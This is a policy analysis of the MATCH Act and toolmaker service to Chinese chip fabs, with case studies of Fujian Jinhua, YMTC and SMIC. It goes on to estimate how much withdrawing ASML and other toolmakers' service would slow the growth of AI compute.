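Supporters of the MATCH Act argue mainly that the present rules leave a gap. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, says the bill closes it by bringing allied toolmakers under the same restrictions. The Vandenberg Coalition stresses that China has imported hundreds of immersion scanners from the Netherlands and that these need constant servicing from ASML. On this view, a ban on new sales does little about machines already in Chinese fabs, which governments can now restrict only by limiting service.

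Supporters of making allied companies stop this work also appeal to fairness. American toolmakers have told Congress that they are at a disadvantage because Lam has to stay out of fabs where Tokyo Electron can keep working. BIS widened this gap in 2023 by allowing Americans to work in those fabs for allied companies. But Washington could close it equally well by relaxing its own rules, so fairness alone can't show that allied companies should stop. Supporters also need the security argument that servicing these machines helps China make chips that the United States has good reason to deny it.

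The Dutch government has formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). It told Politico that this kind of US reach over a Dutch company is unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 27 November Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He also warned that it would damage American interests.

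The American claim to jurisdiction is stronger for some parts of a scanner than for others. A laser made in San Diego clearly contains American engineering, while a Dutch valve with a chip in its controller has a much weaker connection to the United States. The MATCH Act treats both alike. Supporters could reply that a higher threshold would let toolmakers replace American parts until their machines fell below it, a practice called "design out" that companies warned BIS about in 2023. The Act leaves toolmakers almost no way to do this, but only because it claims authority over goods with almost no American content.

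ASML could lose a large amount of sales in China under the MATCH Act, though the highest estimate probably overstates the loss. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue, which at its second-quarter pace would be about €7.5 billion a year, or $9 billion at $1.20 to the euro. The estimate is therefore close to ASML's total sales in China, which include older DUV machines for ordinary chips that the bill would not necessarily affect.

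Service engineers can also help governments enforce the controls. In 2023 a commenter worried that Chinese chip makers might resell whole production lines to military suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in part that equipment exporters usually have staff on site. If a ban removed those staff, the US government would lose people who could notice a missing machine. A licence could let them stay on condition that they report what they see, although Chinese fabs might then be slower to let them in.

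## What happens when service is withdrawn

Three Chinese chip makers have lost toolmakers' engineers because of American export controls. Fujian Jinhua lost them in 2018, while it was still fitting out its fab. YMTC and SMIC lost the American ones in 2022, when both were already selling chips. Jinhua's project stalled for years, while the other two have grown. None of them appears to publish its uptime, so the evidence is mostly wafer counts and press reports. In every case, something besides service changed at the same time.

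### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company set up in 2016 to make DRAM in Jinjiang, south-eastern China. According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), it had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that made 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was months from its deadline for starting full production of some 60,000 a month. UMC, a Taiwanese chip maker, was developing the manufacturing process with Jinhua under licence.

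The American memory maker Micron had accused both companies of stealing its trade secrets, and the US Justice Department brought charges against them, though a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The government put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018, cutting off supplies without waiting for a trial. The reason, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), was that the company was close to completing a large amount of new capacity. Officials evidently wanted to act before that capacity was working.

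Applied Materials' staff left the same day. KLA and Lam recalled their engineers, and ASML, though Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees found out only after the engineers had gone. UMC suspended its development work on 31 October.

Jinhua tried to carry on, still receiving machines from the Beijing toolmaker NAURA and looking for others in Japan and South Korea. But more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent went home to Taiwan, and Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would stop by March 2019 because imported materials were running short, not because machines had broken down. The pilot line therefore probably kept running for several months after the toolmakers' engineers left, and it might have run longer with enough chemicals and wafers.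 In 2019 the research firm TrendForce described the plant as partly idle, according to I-Connect007's *China Embarks Once Again on the Road to DRAM Developmental Independence*.

Jinhua's fab did restart. *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu) cites a November 2022 Nikkei Asia report that Huawei's engineers had arrived to help restart production and convert the plant to logic chips. By late 2024 Jinhua was selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM. *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* (Han) describes the company as having recently emerged from US sanctions, so easier access to suppliers may have helped. *福建晋华与长鑫* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that the project stood still for nearly six years and that Jinhua plans to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, the output it had expected to start building up to in 2019. Six years at that rate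 would have produced 4.3 million wafers, though a new fab takes a long time to reach its full rate.

CXMT, another DRAM maker, gives some idea of what Jinhua might have become. It also started in 2016, with a similar purpose and similar public funding, but Washington took no action against it in 2018. CXMT grew from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to a projected 350,000 by the end of 2026, about 25,000 short of Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

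Service was only part of the difference between CXMT and Jinhua. Huxiu credits CXMT with building its own research and buying patent licences early, whereas Jinhua relied on UMC. When UMC left, Jinhua lost the people who understood its manufacturing process, in addition to the service engineers who understood its machines. Losing service most clearly affected the second line, because ASML was installing it and nobody else could.

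### YMTC, 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, makes NAND flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. These chips consist of a hundred or more layers of film with narrow holes etched down through them all. A flash fab therefore depends heavily on deposition and etching, where Applied Materials and Lam are strong. When the United States tightened its rules in October 2022, YMTC was already producing in volume and stood to lose a great deal. Han and Ke date the withdrawal of Applied, Lam and KLA engineers from Chinese fabs to 12 October in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*.

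YMTC's capacity has grown anyway. Its two Wuhan fabs could process 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and analysts expected another 65,000 in 2025, a rise of about 40%, according to TrendForce. In 2025 the company set up a business to build a third fab, with registered capital of 20.7 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* cites a source who said that YMTC had completed a new fab in 2026, planned two more, and now made over 10% of the world's NAND flash. The source also said its first-quarter revenue was over 20 billion yuan, more than double the year before. Memory prices were rising steeply, so the wafer counts are better evidence about its machines than the revenue is.

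These figures don't show how much the cut-off hurt YMTC. They begin more than two years after the engineers left, so YMTC could have had a very bad 2023 and recovered. They also measure capacity, and a fab with poor uptime processes fewer wafers than its capacity. YMTC might have grown faster with American help. But a fab failing for lack of service would hardly have added capacity for 65,000 wafers a month.

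YMTC probably replaced some American help with Japanese, Dutch and Chinese help. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies rose substantially as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers. Chinese purchases from the five big toolmakers rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. These figures aren't specific to YMTC, but they show that a Chinese fab refused by Lam had other toolmakers to ask.

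### SMIC, which kept ASML

SMIC is China's largest contract chip maker and makes Huawei's processors. The US government put it on the Entity List in 2020, but applied a permissive licensing policy and kept granting licences for equipment. The October 2022 rules therefore affected service for SMIC's advanced lines more than the listing did.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2024 that the company still had employees inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce. But its service was already limited. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most machines in China but cannot use American spare parts that fall under export control. SMIC has therefore been experiencing a mild version of a full ban's effects.

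SMIC's technology has advanced since the American engineers left. It was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which argues for a ban on servicing. SMIC now makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor on a more advanced process, N+3, using only DUV scanners and printing the finest layers in several exposures.

The price is high. The institute estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as low as 20%. On SMIC's older 7-nanometre process, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the defect density at about 0.14, roughly double TSMC's on its 5- and 6-nanometre processes. A simple formula turns defect density *D* into yield for a chip of area *A*:

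yield = e^(−D × A)

If the defect density is per square centimetre, as is usual, a large AI chip of 6 square centimetres would have a yield of about 43% at SMIC, compared with 66% at half that density. SMIC would therefore need about 50% more wafers to get the same number of good chips.

Most of the extra defects probably come from the extra exposures needed without EUV. According to one comparison, a 7-nanometre process uses about 19 masks for multiple patterning without EUV and about 10 with it. Some defects could also come from etching machines that Lam no longer tunes and inspection machines that KLA no longer calibrates. Outsiders can't separate the two causes. A fab that loses service may keep every machine running but scrap more chips, which wouldn't show up in a count of wafers.

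### Were new fabs hurt more than running ones?

If a fab needs its toolmakers most while it is adding machines, withdrawing service should stop new capacity quickly and reduce existing output slowly. The three cases fit this pattern, but they also differ in other ways.

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the fab | Pilot line running, second line in installation | In volume production | In volume production |
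| Who left | Applied, KLA, Lam, ASML and UMC | Applied, KLA, Lam | Applied, KLA, Lam (advanced lines) |
| Output afterwards | Partly idle; stalled for nearly six years | Capacity of 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, and rising | Moved from 7 to about 5 nanometres, at high cost |
| What else changed | Loss of materials and process partner; criminal case | More purchases from other toolmakers; state support | ASML stayed; Huawei bought the chips despite the cost |

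Jinhua's new line stopped at once, its pilot line probably ran for some months, and the two established companies kept producing. But Jinhua lost its process partner and ASML as well as the American toolmakers, so it may have suffered more partly because more people left, and not only because the fab was new.

A better test would be a running fab that every toolmaker had left, or a new fab that only the American toolmakers had left. No running fab has yet lost every toolmaker. The fab that YMTC finished in 2026 is close to the second case, and it suggests that a fab can now get etching and deposition machines installed without the American companies, at least where Japanese and Chinese companies will sell to it. Fabs seem to depend most on a toolmaker for installation when no other company makes the tool, as with the scanner at Jinhua.

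Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chip maker, may soon provide more evidence. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam, Applied, KLA and others restricting shipments of tools and materials to two Hua Hong plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026). American officials believe the plants may be involved in making China's most advanced chips. If the plants are new to that work, their progress over the next year or two will show how much a fab moving to more advanced chips needs American toolmakers while ASML can still help it.

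### If ASML left China

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced lithography and etching machines in China to be inoperable within a year of a full withdrawal. It doesn't name the experts or give their reasoning, and its own author expects the fabs to keep going. After reports in August 2024 that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's service licences lapse, Evertiq wrote that the machines would become inoperable from 2025. This did not happen, but ASML was still servicing machines in China in 2026, so the forecast remains untested.

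The American Enterprise Institute makes the best argument for a quick collapse. It says that immersion scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. If nobody else could do this work, half the fleet would be overdue three months after ASML withdrew service, and all of it after six. Overdue machines would take some time to fail, so the collapse would take about a year.

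Once service is withdrawn, the number of scanners that stay in use depends on how often local crews can service them successfully. China has 343 immersion scanners, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). If each scanner needs a major service twice a year and is lost for good when a service fails, a local crew that succeeds with probability *p* each time would keep an average of 343 × p^(2t) running after *t* years.

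| Chance that a local crew succeeds | Scanners running after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86 | 5 |
| 90% | 278 | 182 |
| 98% | 329 | 304 |

These illustrative numbers are too pessimistic in one respect, because a crew can try again or take parts from a dead machine. Even so, a near-total halt within a year would require crews to fail about half the time or more. That seems unlikely while they have parts, because many of them would be the Chinese engineers who do the work for ASML today. Their success rate would fall as the parts ran out, so a slow decline that speeds up in the second or third year is more likely than a sudden stop.

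The institute wants ASML to stop servicing the fleet, and says that the fleet could run indefinitely if service continued. That is true, but the fleet would not necessarily stop if service ended.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, wants service to continue. At an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026, he predicted that others would immediately take over the servicing if ASML stopped. He was speaking with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. According to 王, Fouquet added that ASML knows the true condition of its machines because it maintains them, and that it would lose "control" of them if it left.

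YMTC and SMIC have both run without American engineers for four years, which fits his description of fabs that still run without a toolmaker's service. The comparison with ASML is weaker than he made it sound, because a fab can replace a failing Lam etcher with a rival's machine but has almost nowhere else to buy an immersion scanner. ChinaTalk doubts that a ban would halt the fabs, but says that if ASML's machines did stop working, the result might be a "death knell" for advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

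ASML also has money at stake. Service in China brings in an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+, and a law that ended that service would block new sales as well.

It is also unclear how much control ASML has now. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that adapts DUV machines for multiple patterning. The American Enterprise Institute cites reports that Chinese engineers have kept building their own tools for this. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs are preparing for a service ban by using outside engineers and grey-market parts to rework older ASML machines. All this happened while ASML's staff were still working in China.

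ASML may still have some power over its customers because it could withdraw service. A chip maker that takes a scanner apart to copy it, or passes its data to a rival toolmaker, risks losing the help that keeps its other scanners running. If governments make ASML leave for good, the chip maker no longer has that reason to hold back, so the threat works best if it is never carried out.

### How China came to have 343 scanners

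Shilov reports that 270 of the 343 immersion machines are ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre processors. Other estimates are close, with @lithos_graphein counting about 350 and IO+ more than 300. Immersion scanners are a minority of ASML's machines in China. ASML's China president told TMTPost (2023) that the country had almost 1,400 of the company's machines of all types.

Chinese chip makers bought many of their immersion scanners while they could see restrictions coming. "Stockpiled" is a slightly misleading word for these machines, since most are apparently printing wafers and not sitting in storage. The American Enterprise Institute says that the gap between the American rules of 2022 and the tighter Dutch ones of September 2024 gave the chip makers two years to buy. It estimates that they bought close to 90 of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024, which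 would mean that about a quarter of China's fleet arrived in a single year. The estimate is based on China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales that year, not on a count of deliveries. Some of the machines went into ordinary expansion that would have happened anyway.

The buying has since slowed. China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33% in 2025 to about 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Because the fleet is large, chip makers could soften a withdrawal of service by stripping some scanners for parts, but they would lose the wafers those scanners print.

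The purchases also show that chip makers can prepare when governments announce a cut-off long before they enforce it. Jinhua's staff had no warning and no time to stock up. Chinese chip makers have known since at least August 2024 that they might lose ASML's engineers, so they have had more than two years to stockpile laser parts, valves and sensors.

### China's own immersion scanner

In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. A day later Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and took in teams from two older lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng.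 It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

A few machines will not replace ASML's fleet. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need about 17 years to build 343 scanners, while ASML expects to ship around 130 in 2026. Reuters' source said that the Chinese machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that making a few scanners is different from making scanners that stay accurate and fast over thousands of wafer runs. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that qualifying the Chinese machines for production could take many months, that delays at local suppliers have held back output, and that some critical parts come from Japan.

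Each scanner needs other products that China struggles to make:

- The track, which coats the wafer and develops the pattern, comes almost always from Tokyo Electron. China's Kingsemi can make tracks for 28-nanometre chips and is working on 14.
- Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion printing.
- Beijing RSLaser's prototype of the right kind of laser suits chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, well behind what an immersion scanner needs. RSLaser may therefore be a weaker source of spare lasers for ASML's immersion scanners than it first appears.

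Forecasts of when China will catch up differ by years, partly because they describe different achievements. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years (2028 to 2031) and no viable EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a commercially viable Chinese scanner able to make 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. A machine good enough only for 28-nanometre chips could fulfil the UBS forecast for immersion machines long before China has a scanner that meets the AI Futures Project's standard.

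SMEE's record supports the later dates. It built a prototype of an earlier scanner in 2011 but never achieved steady sales, and in late 2023 one of its shareholders had to retract a claim that SMEE had developed a machine for 28-nanometre chips. However, Aishengna has customers waiting, and its machine could be useful without matching ASML's. If governments withdrew service in 2027, fabs that could no longer get their ASML scanners repaired would accept a slower and less accurate machine.

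### Do cut-offs speed up replacement?

Fouquet argued at the Semafor event that refusing a technology completely pushes customers to develop their own. Chinese chip makers have bought more from Chinese toolmakers since the American controls began, and those toolmakers had record revenue in 2025. According to Fintool (2025), Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing requires at least half the equipment in new chip-making capacity to be Chinese. Officials relax the rule for advanced production lines where no Chinese machine exists yet.

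It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China's plan to build its own immersion and EUV machines dates from 2015, years before Jinhua lost its engineers. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that the state's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, in addition to about $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. The committee argues that further restrictions would not speed up the effort, because Beijing already gives it the highest priority and Chinese toolmakers may be unable to spend more money usefully.

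The committee is probably right about the money but less so about the customers. A new toolmaker needs fabs that will run its early, unreliable machines and report what goes wrong. A chip maker has strong reason to do this only if it can't buy from ASML or Lam. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in September 2025, a year after the Dutch government extended its controls to two more of ASML's immersion models.

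A service cut-off can speed up domestic replacement only as far as the technology allows. Chinese companies supply around 18% of the country's lithography equipment and about a quarter of its measuring equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. KLA's measurement engineers left the advanced fabs in 2022, while ASML's lithography engineers stayed. If a cut-off alone produced replacements, the Chinese share should be much higher in measurement than in lithography. The small gap suggests that how hard a machine is to make matters more than whether its foreign maker has left.

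Some people think that continued service is what helps China's toolmakers. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that allied and American servicing speeds up work on China's immersion scanners, and that existing US rules allow a response. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, predicted to a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. Working ASML scanners could help by giving Chinese engineers something to measure their own machine against and by keeping the fabs earning money while it improves. A fab can also test the new machine cheaply by using it for a few easy layers and printing the rest on ASML's machines.

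@lithos_graphein argues the reverse. As long as Chinese fabs can use some of ASML's immersion scanners, no domestic competitor can win their business, and the chips they make on those scanners will become obsolete, so Washington gains by waiting. On this view, a service ban would give Aishengna those customers as well as ASML's machines and their data. The point about customers fits what has happened in etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers gained ground after the American companies had to pull back.

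Chiu and @lithos_graphein could each be right about a different period. Until Aishengna has a machine that fabs can use in production, ASML's service mostly keeps the fabs running, and ending it would hurt them more than it helped Aishengna. Once the machine is usable, ending ASML's service would push customers towards Aishengna. If UBS is right about the dates, a ban starting in 2027 would come one to four years before the machine is usable.

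## How far withdrawing service would slow the growth of AI compute

To slow the growth of AI compute everywhere, a service brake would have to act on fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that today get all the help they want. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Fast growth of AI compute needs more advanced wafers, so chip makers have to install more machines and keep their existing ones running.
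2. Those machines need the toolmaker's service.
3. Nobody can replace that service before the delay matters.
4. Those who control the service would withhold it in time.

The Chinese cut-offs and the estimates of substitution time are mainly evidence about whether chipmakers depend on the toolmakers' service. They do for EUV machines, most of all during installation. The case is much weaker for etching and deposition machines, because a fab can buy a rival's machines unless all the toolmakers withdraw together. Whether anyone could replace the service in time depends partly on what AI and robots learn to do, and whether those who control the service would withdraw it depends on what they would lose by doing so.

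AI compute can grow without an increase in wafer production. Chip makers can give AI a larger share of the wafers they already produce, designers can get more computing power out of each wafer, and AI developers can get more work out of each chip. The larger these gains can be, the less withdrawing service would slow the growth of AI compute.

### Three ways AI could speed up its own growth

The case for a brake is strongest if AI itself begins to drive the expansion. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops that could cause this. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which make better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps to build more fabs, which make more chips. An intelligence explosion, meaning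 rapid and accelerating AI progress, could come from the software loop alone, from the software and chip technology loops together, or from all three.

| Loop | What grows | Does it need new machines in fabs? | Chance that it alone keeps progress accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Results from the same chips | No | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Computing power of each chip | Only if the new chips need a new manufacturing process | About 65% |
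| Chip production | Number of chips | Yes | About 80% |

The chances in the table come from Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, and apply once AI can do AI research. A loop accelerates if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, even though improvements get harder to find. The percentages are judgements based on qualitative arguments, so their ranking is more informative than their exact values.

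Stopping installation would block the loop that Forethought considers most likely to sustain itself. But that loop is also the slowest, because building a fab takes much longer than training a model, and Forethought expects AI to automate it last. If chip technology alone has a 65% chance of keeping progress accelerating, there is at least a 65% chance that progress could accelerate without any new fabs, though probably more slowly than with them.

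A fab can often make a better chip on the machines it already has. When an engineer, or an AI, finds a more efficient layout for a processor, the fab only needs new masks to print it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the second quarter. But many improvements come from printing finer features, which may require new scanners. The chip technology loop also depends on existing machines continuing to work, so it would slow more if toolmakers stopped maintaining machines than if they stopped installing new ones.

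### How fast compute and EUV output are growing

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia's chips.

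The world's stock of AI compute passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the most common Nvidia GPU in 2023 and 2024, early in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Most of this stock is new because additions grow so fast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the latest year's additions make up about 60% of the stock, and the last two years' additions about 84%.

Growth may slow even without a brake, because this rate is so expensive to sustain. Three more years at this rate would make annual additions almost 16 times as large. Even if a dollar bought 60% more computing power each year, annual spending would have to nearly quadruple. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year already.

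The supply of EUV machines grows much more slowly. In July ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines this year, planned 30% more for 2027 (about 85) and was looking into another 30% for 2028 (about 110). This year's 65 would be over 50% more than it shipped in 2025, according to the earnings call transcribed in *ASML Holding NV*. Output of DUV immersion machines would rise at the same rate, from about 130 to 170 and then 220.

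In October ASML warned that even this planned supply would fall short of AI-driven demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). It is now studying an expansion beyond the second 30%, and some chip makers have expressed interest in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). Those forecasts could still change, since expressing interest does not commit a chip maker to buying.

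ASML's order book grew quickly in late 2025. In the third quarter ASML took €5.4 billion of new orders, €3.6 billion of them for EUV machines (ASML, 2025), and its backlog of undelivered orders was more than €35.2 billion (Particle.news, *ASML Posts Q3 Beat, Raises Outlook on EUV Strength and High‑NA Progress*). In the fourth quarter it took another €13.2 billion of orders, €7.4 billion of them for EUV, and the backlog reached about €38.8 billion by year-end, according to the results it published in January 2026. That would be only ten or eleven months of sales at the 2026 rate, but the backlog has probably grown since, because ASML called its orders in the first half of 2026 "extremely strong".

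ASML's limited output thus already slows growth, since chip makers would install more EUV machines if they could get them. Suppose that about 350 are running at the end of 2026, which is the 314 on ASML's list from the spring plus most of the machines it has shipped since. Under ASML's plans, the fleet would reach about 545 by the end of 2028. If ASML kept making 65 machines a year, the fleet would reach 480, or 12% fewer than planned. If installation stopped, it would stay at 350, or 36% fewer.

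### Wafers that AI does not use yet

On ASML's plans, the EUV fleet would grow by about a quarter in 2027 and again in 2028. AI compute additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so most of that growth must come from something other than new machines. It helps to split it into three factors:

growth in additions = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in computing power per wafer

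2.5 ≈ 1.25 × 1.54 × 1.3

The 1.25 is the growth of the EUV fleet, used here as a proxy for the output of advanced wafers. The 1.3 is an assumption. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 did 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, or about 60% more each year. Part of that gain came from finer manufacturing processes, so 30% seems reasonable for a fab that can't add machines. The remaining 1.54 is the growth in AI's share of wafers.

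If installation stopped and the other two factors carried on, annual additions of AI compute would still double every year (1.54 × 1.3 = 2.0). This is possible because AI uses a small share of advanced logic wafers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of them, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. The rest went into products such as phone and laptop processors. If AI's share grew 1.54-fold a year, it would reach 44% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. Phone and computer makers would compete for wafers long before then.

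A separate estimate of how many machines AI uses gives a similar result. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about three and a half EUV machines are enough for a gigawatt of AI data centres, presumably meaning a gigawatt's worth of chips each year. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by early 2026 draw over 10 gigawatts and that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, which implies about 20 gigawatts of data centres. If 60% of that capacity was added in the latest year, printing its chips took about 42 machines, or 13% of the 314 in operation.

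Once AI has used up this reserve, each missing EUV machine would remove the chips for some $14 billion of data centres a year, based on Patel's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, an online compilation of analysts' estimates, predicts that ASML's output will become the main bottleneck from 2028, with a hard ceiling of about 100 machines a year by 2030. ASML's own plans would exceed that ceiling in 2028, but 2028 still seems a plausible date for the bottleneck to begin.

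High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging have no such reserve. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Withdrawing service from packaging machines would therefore slow AI at once and affect almost nothing else. But packaging does not need EUV, and several companies make the machines for it, so chip makers depend less on any one toolmaker's service. Memory is an intermediate case, because its makers can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory, as long as AI buyers outbid those who need DRAM for phones and computers.

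Withdrawing service from either EUV or packaging tools therefore has a drawback. Chip makers depend most on ASML for EUV, but that is also where AI chip companies could take the most wafers from other buyers to make up for lost output. In packaging, AI chip companies have no capacity left to take from other buyers, but the toolmakers are easier to replace.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI has already taken all the advanced wafers it can get. Its compute can then grow only through more machines and better chips, and multiplying 1.25 by 1.3 gives growth in additions of about 60% a year. Let the stock of AI compute stand at 100, and let last year's additions also be 100. (The real figure is nearer 60, but round numbers are easier to follow.) If additions change by a factor *g* each year, the stock after three years is

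100 + 100 × (g + g² + g³)

| | *g* | Additions in years 1, 2 and 3 | Stock after three years | When the stock would get there without a brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | 1.6 | 160, 256, 410 | 926 | 3 years |
| Installation stops, chips improve 30% a year | 1.3 | 130, 169, 220 | 619 | 2 years 3 months |
| Installation stops, chips stay the same | 1.0 | 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 1 year 7 months |
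| All service stops, output halves every year | 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 | 188 | 7 months |

The second row is the most realistic version of an installation stop, since chip designers are unlikely to stop improving their chips. After three years, the stock of compute is a third lower than it would have been without the stop, but it reaches that level only nine months later. If the stop lasts five years, the stock would be about 1,280 instead of 2,630, a delay of a year and a half.

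Stopping all service has a much larger effect, a delay of almost two and a half years. The halving is an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast a fab's uptime falls without its toolmakers. It may overstate the decline, given how long YMTC and SMIC have kept running without their American toolmakers, but neither has an EUV machine that needs a new collector mirror every few weeks.

The stock of AI compute does not shrink in any row of the table, because withdrawing service slows only the addition of new chips. The chips already in data centres keep training and running AI systems, so a government afraid of what those data centres can do today would gain nothing from withdrawing service.

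Unlike in the example, AI currently still has wafers left to take, so this calculation uses recent growth rates. It starts with a stock of 100 and additions of 60 last year, with additions growing 2.5-fold a year. Without a brake, the stock reaches 1,563 after three years. If installation stops but additions still double each year, it reaches 940. Without the brake, it would have reached 940 eight months earlier, so the delay is almost the same as in the example.

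An installation stop would also have to cover upgrades, because a chip maker that could not install new scanners would want as many upgrades as it could get for its old ones. ASML sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, and its combined sales of service and upgrades rose to €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Parts, wafers and chips already in hand

These estimates assume that a withdrawal takes effect at once, but several stocks would soften it. The largest is the machines already installed. A new lithography machine takes more than a year to add to the supply of chips, so stopping installation today would leave the first year's additions almost unchanged. In the example, the stock of AI compute would grow by 160 in the first year, 208 in the second and 270 in the third, reaching 738 instead of 619. The delay would fall from nine months to five or six. A government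 that wanted slower growth in 2029 would have to stop installation around the beginning of 2028.

Spare parts matter only if the toolmakers also stop maintenance. If chip makers had enough parts and skilled people to keep output level for one year before it began to halve, the stock after three years would be 275 instead of 188. With enough for two years, it would be 350, close to the 400 it would reach if the toolmakers stopped only installations.

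Probably few chip makers outside China hold that much. ASML delivers parts quickly, so they have had little reason to buy their own stock. Building one up would also take time, especially for collector mirrors, because the world's 314 EUV machines already use about 2,900 a year. A standing power to order a withdrawal of service would give chip makers a reason to start stockpiling, as the threat of losing ASML has done in China.

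Wafers already in production would delay the slowdown by a few months. If it takes six months to turn a bare wafer into a working chip in a data centre, then half a year's additions are on the way at any moment. To account for this when estimating how many wafers AI uses, Epoch AI shifts each quarter's chips back by the time they took to make and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold. Finished chips may also wait for a building and electricity. In the worst row of the table, a six-month delay before additions began to fall would lift the stock after three years from 188 to about 231. But unfinished wafers still need working machines, so many would be stranded if a fab stopped suddenly.

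Retiring old chips, by contrast, would slow growth in the stock. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia GPU at three to six years. Its *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirement out of its totals because so few chips in the stock are old. That simplification is sensible while additions grow 2.5-fold a year, but would be less so under a brake. If every chip lasted exactly six years, about 6% of today's stock would be gone in three years. The share would be 40% if every chip lasted four years, and 100% if every chip lasted three.

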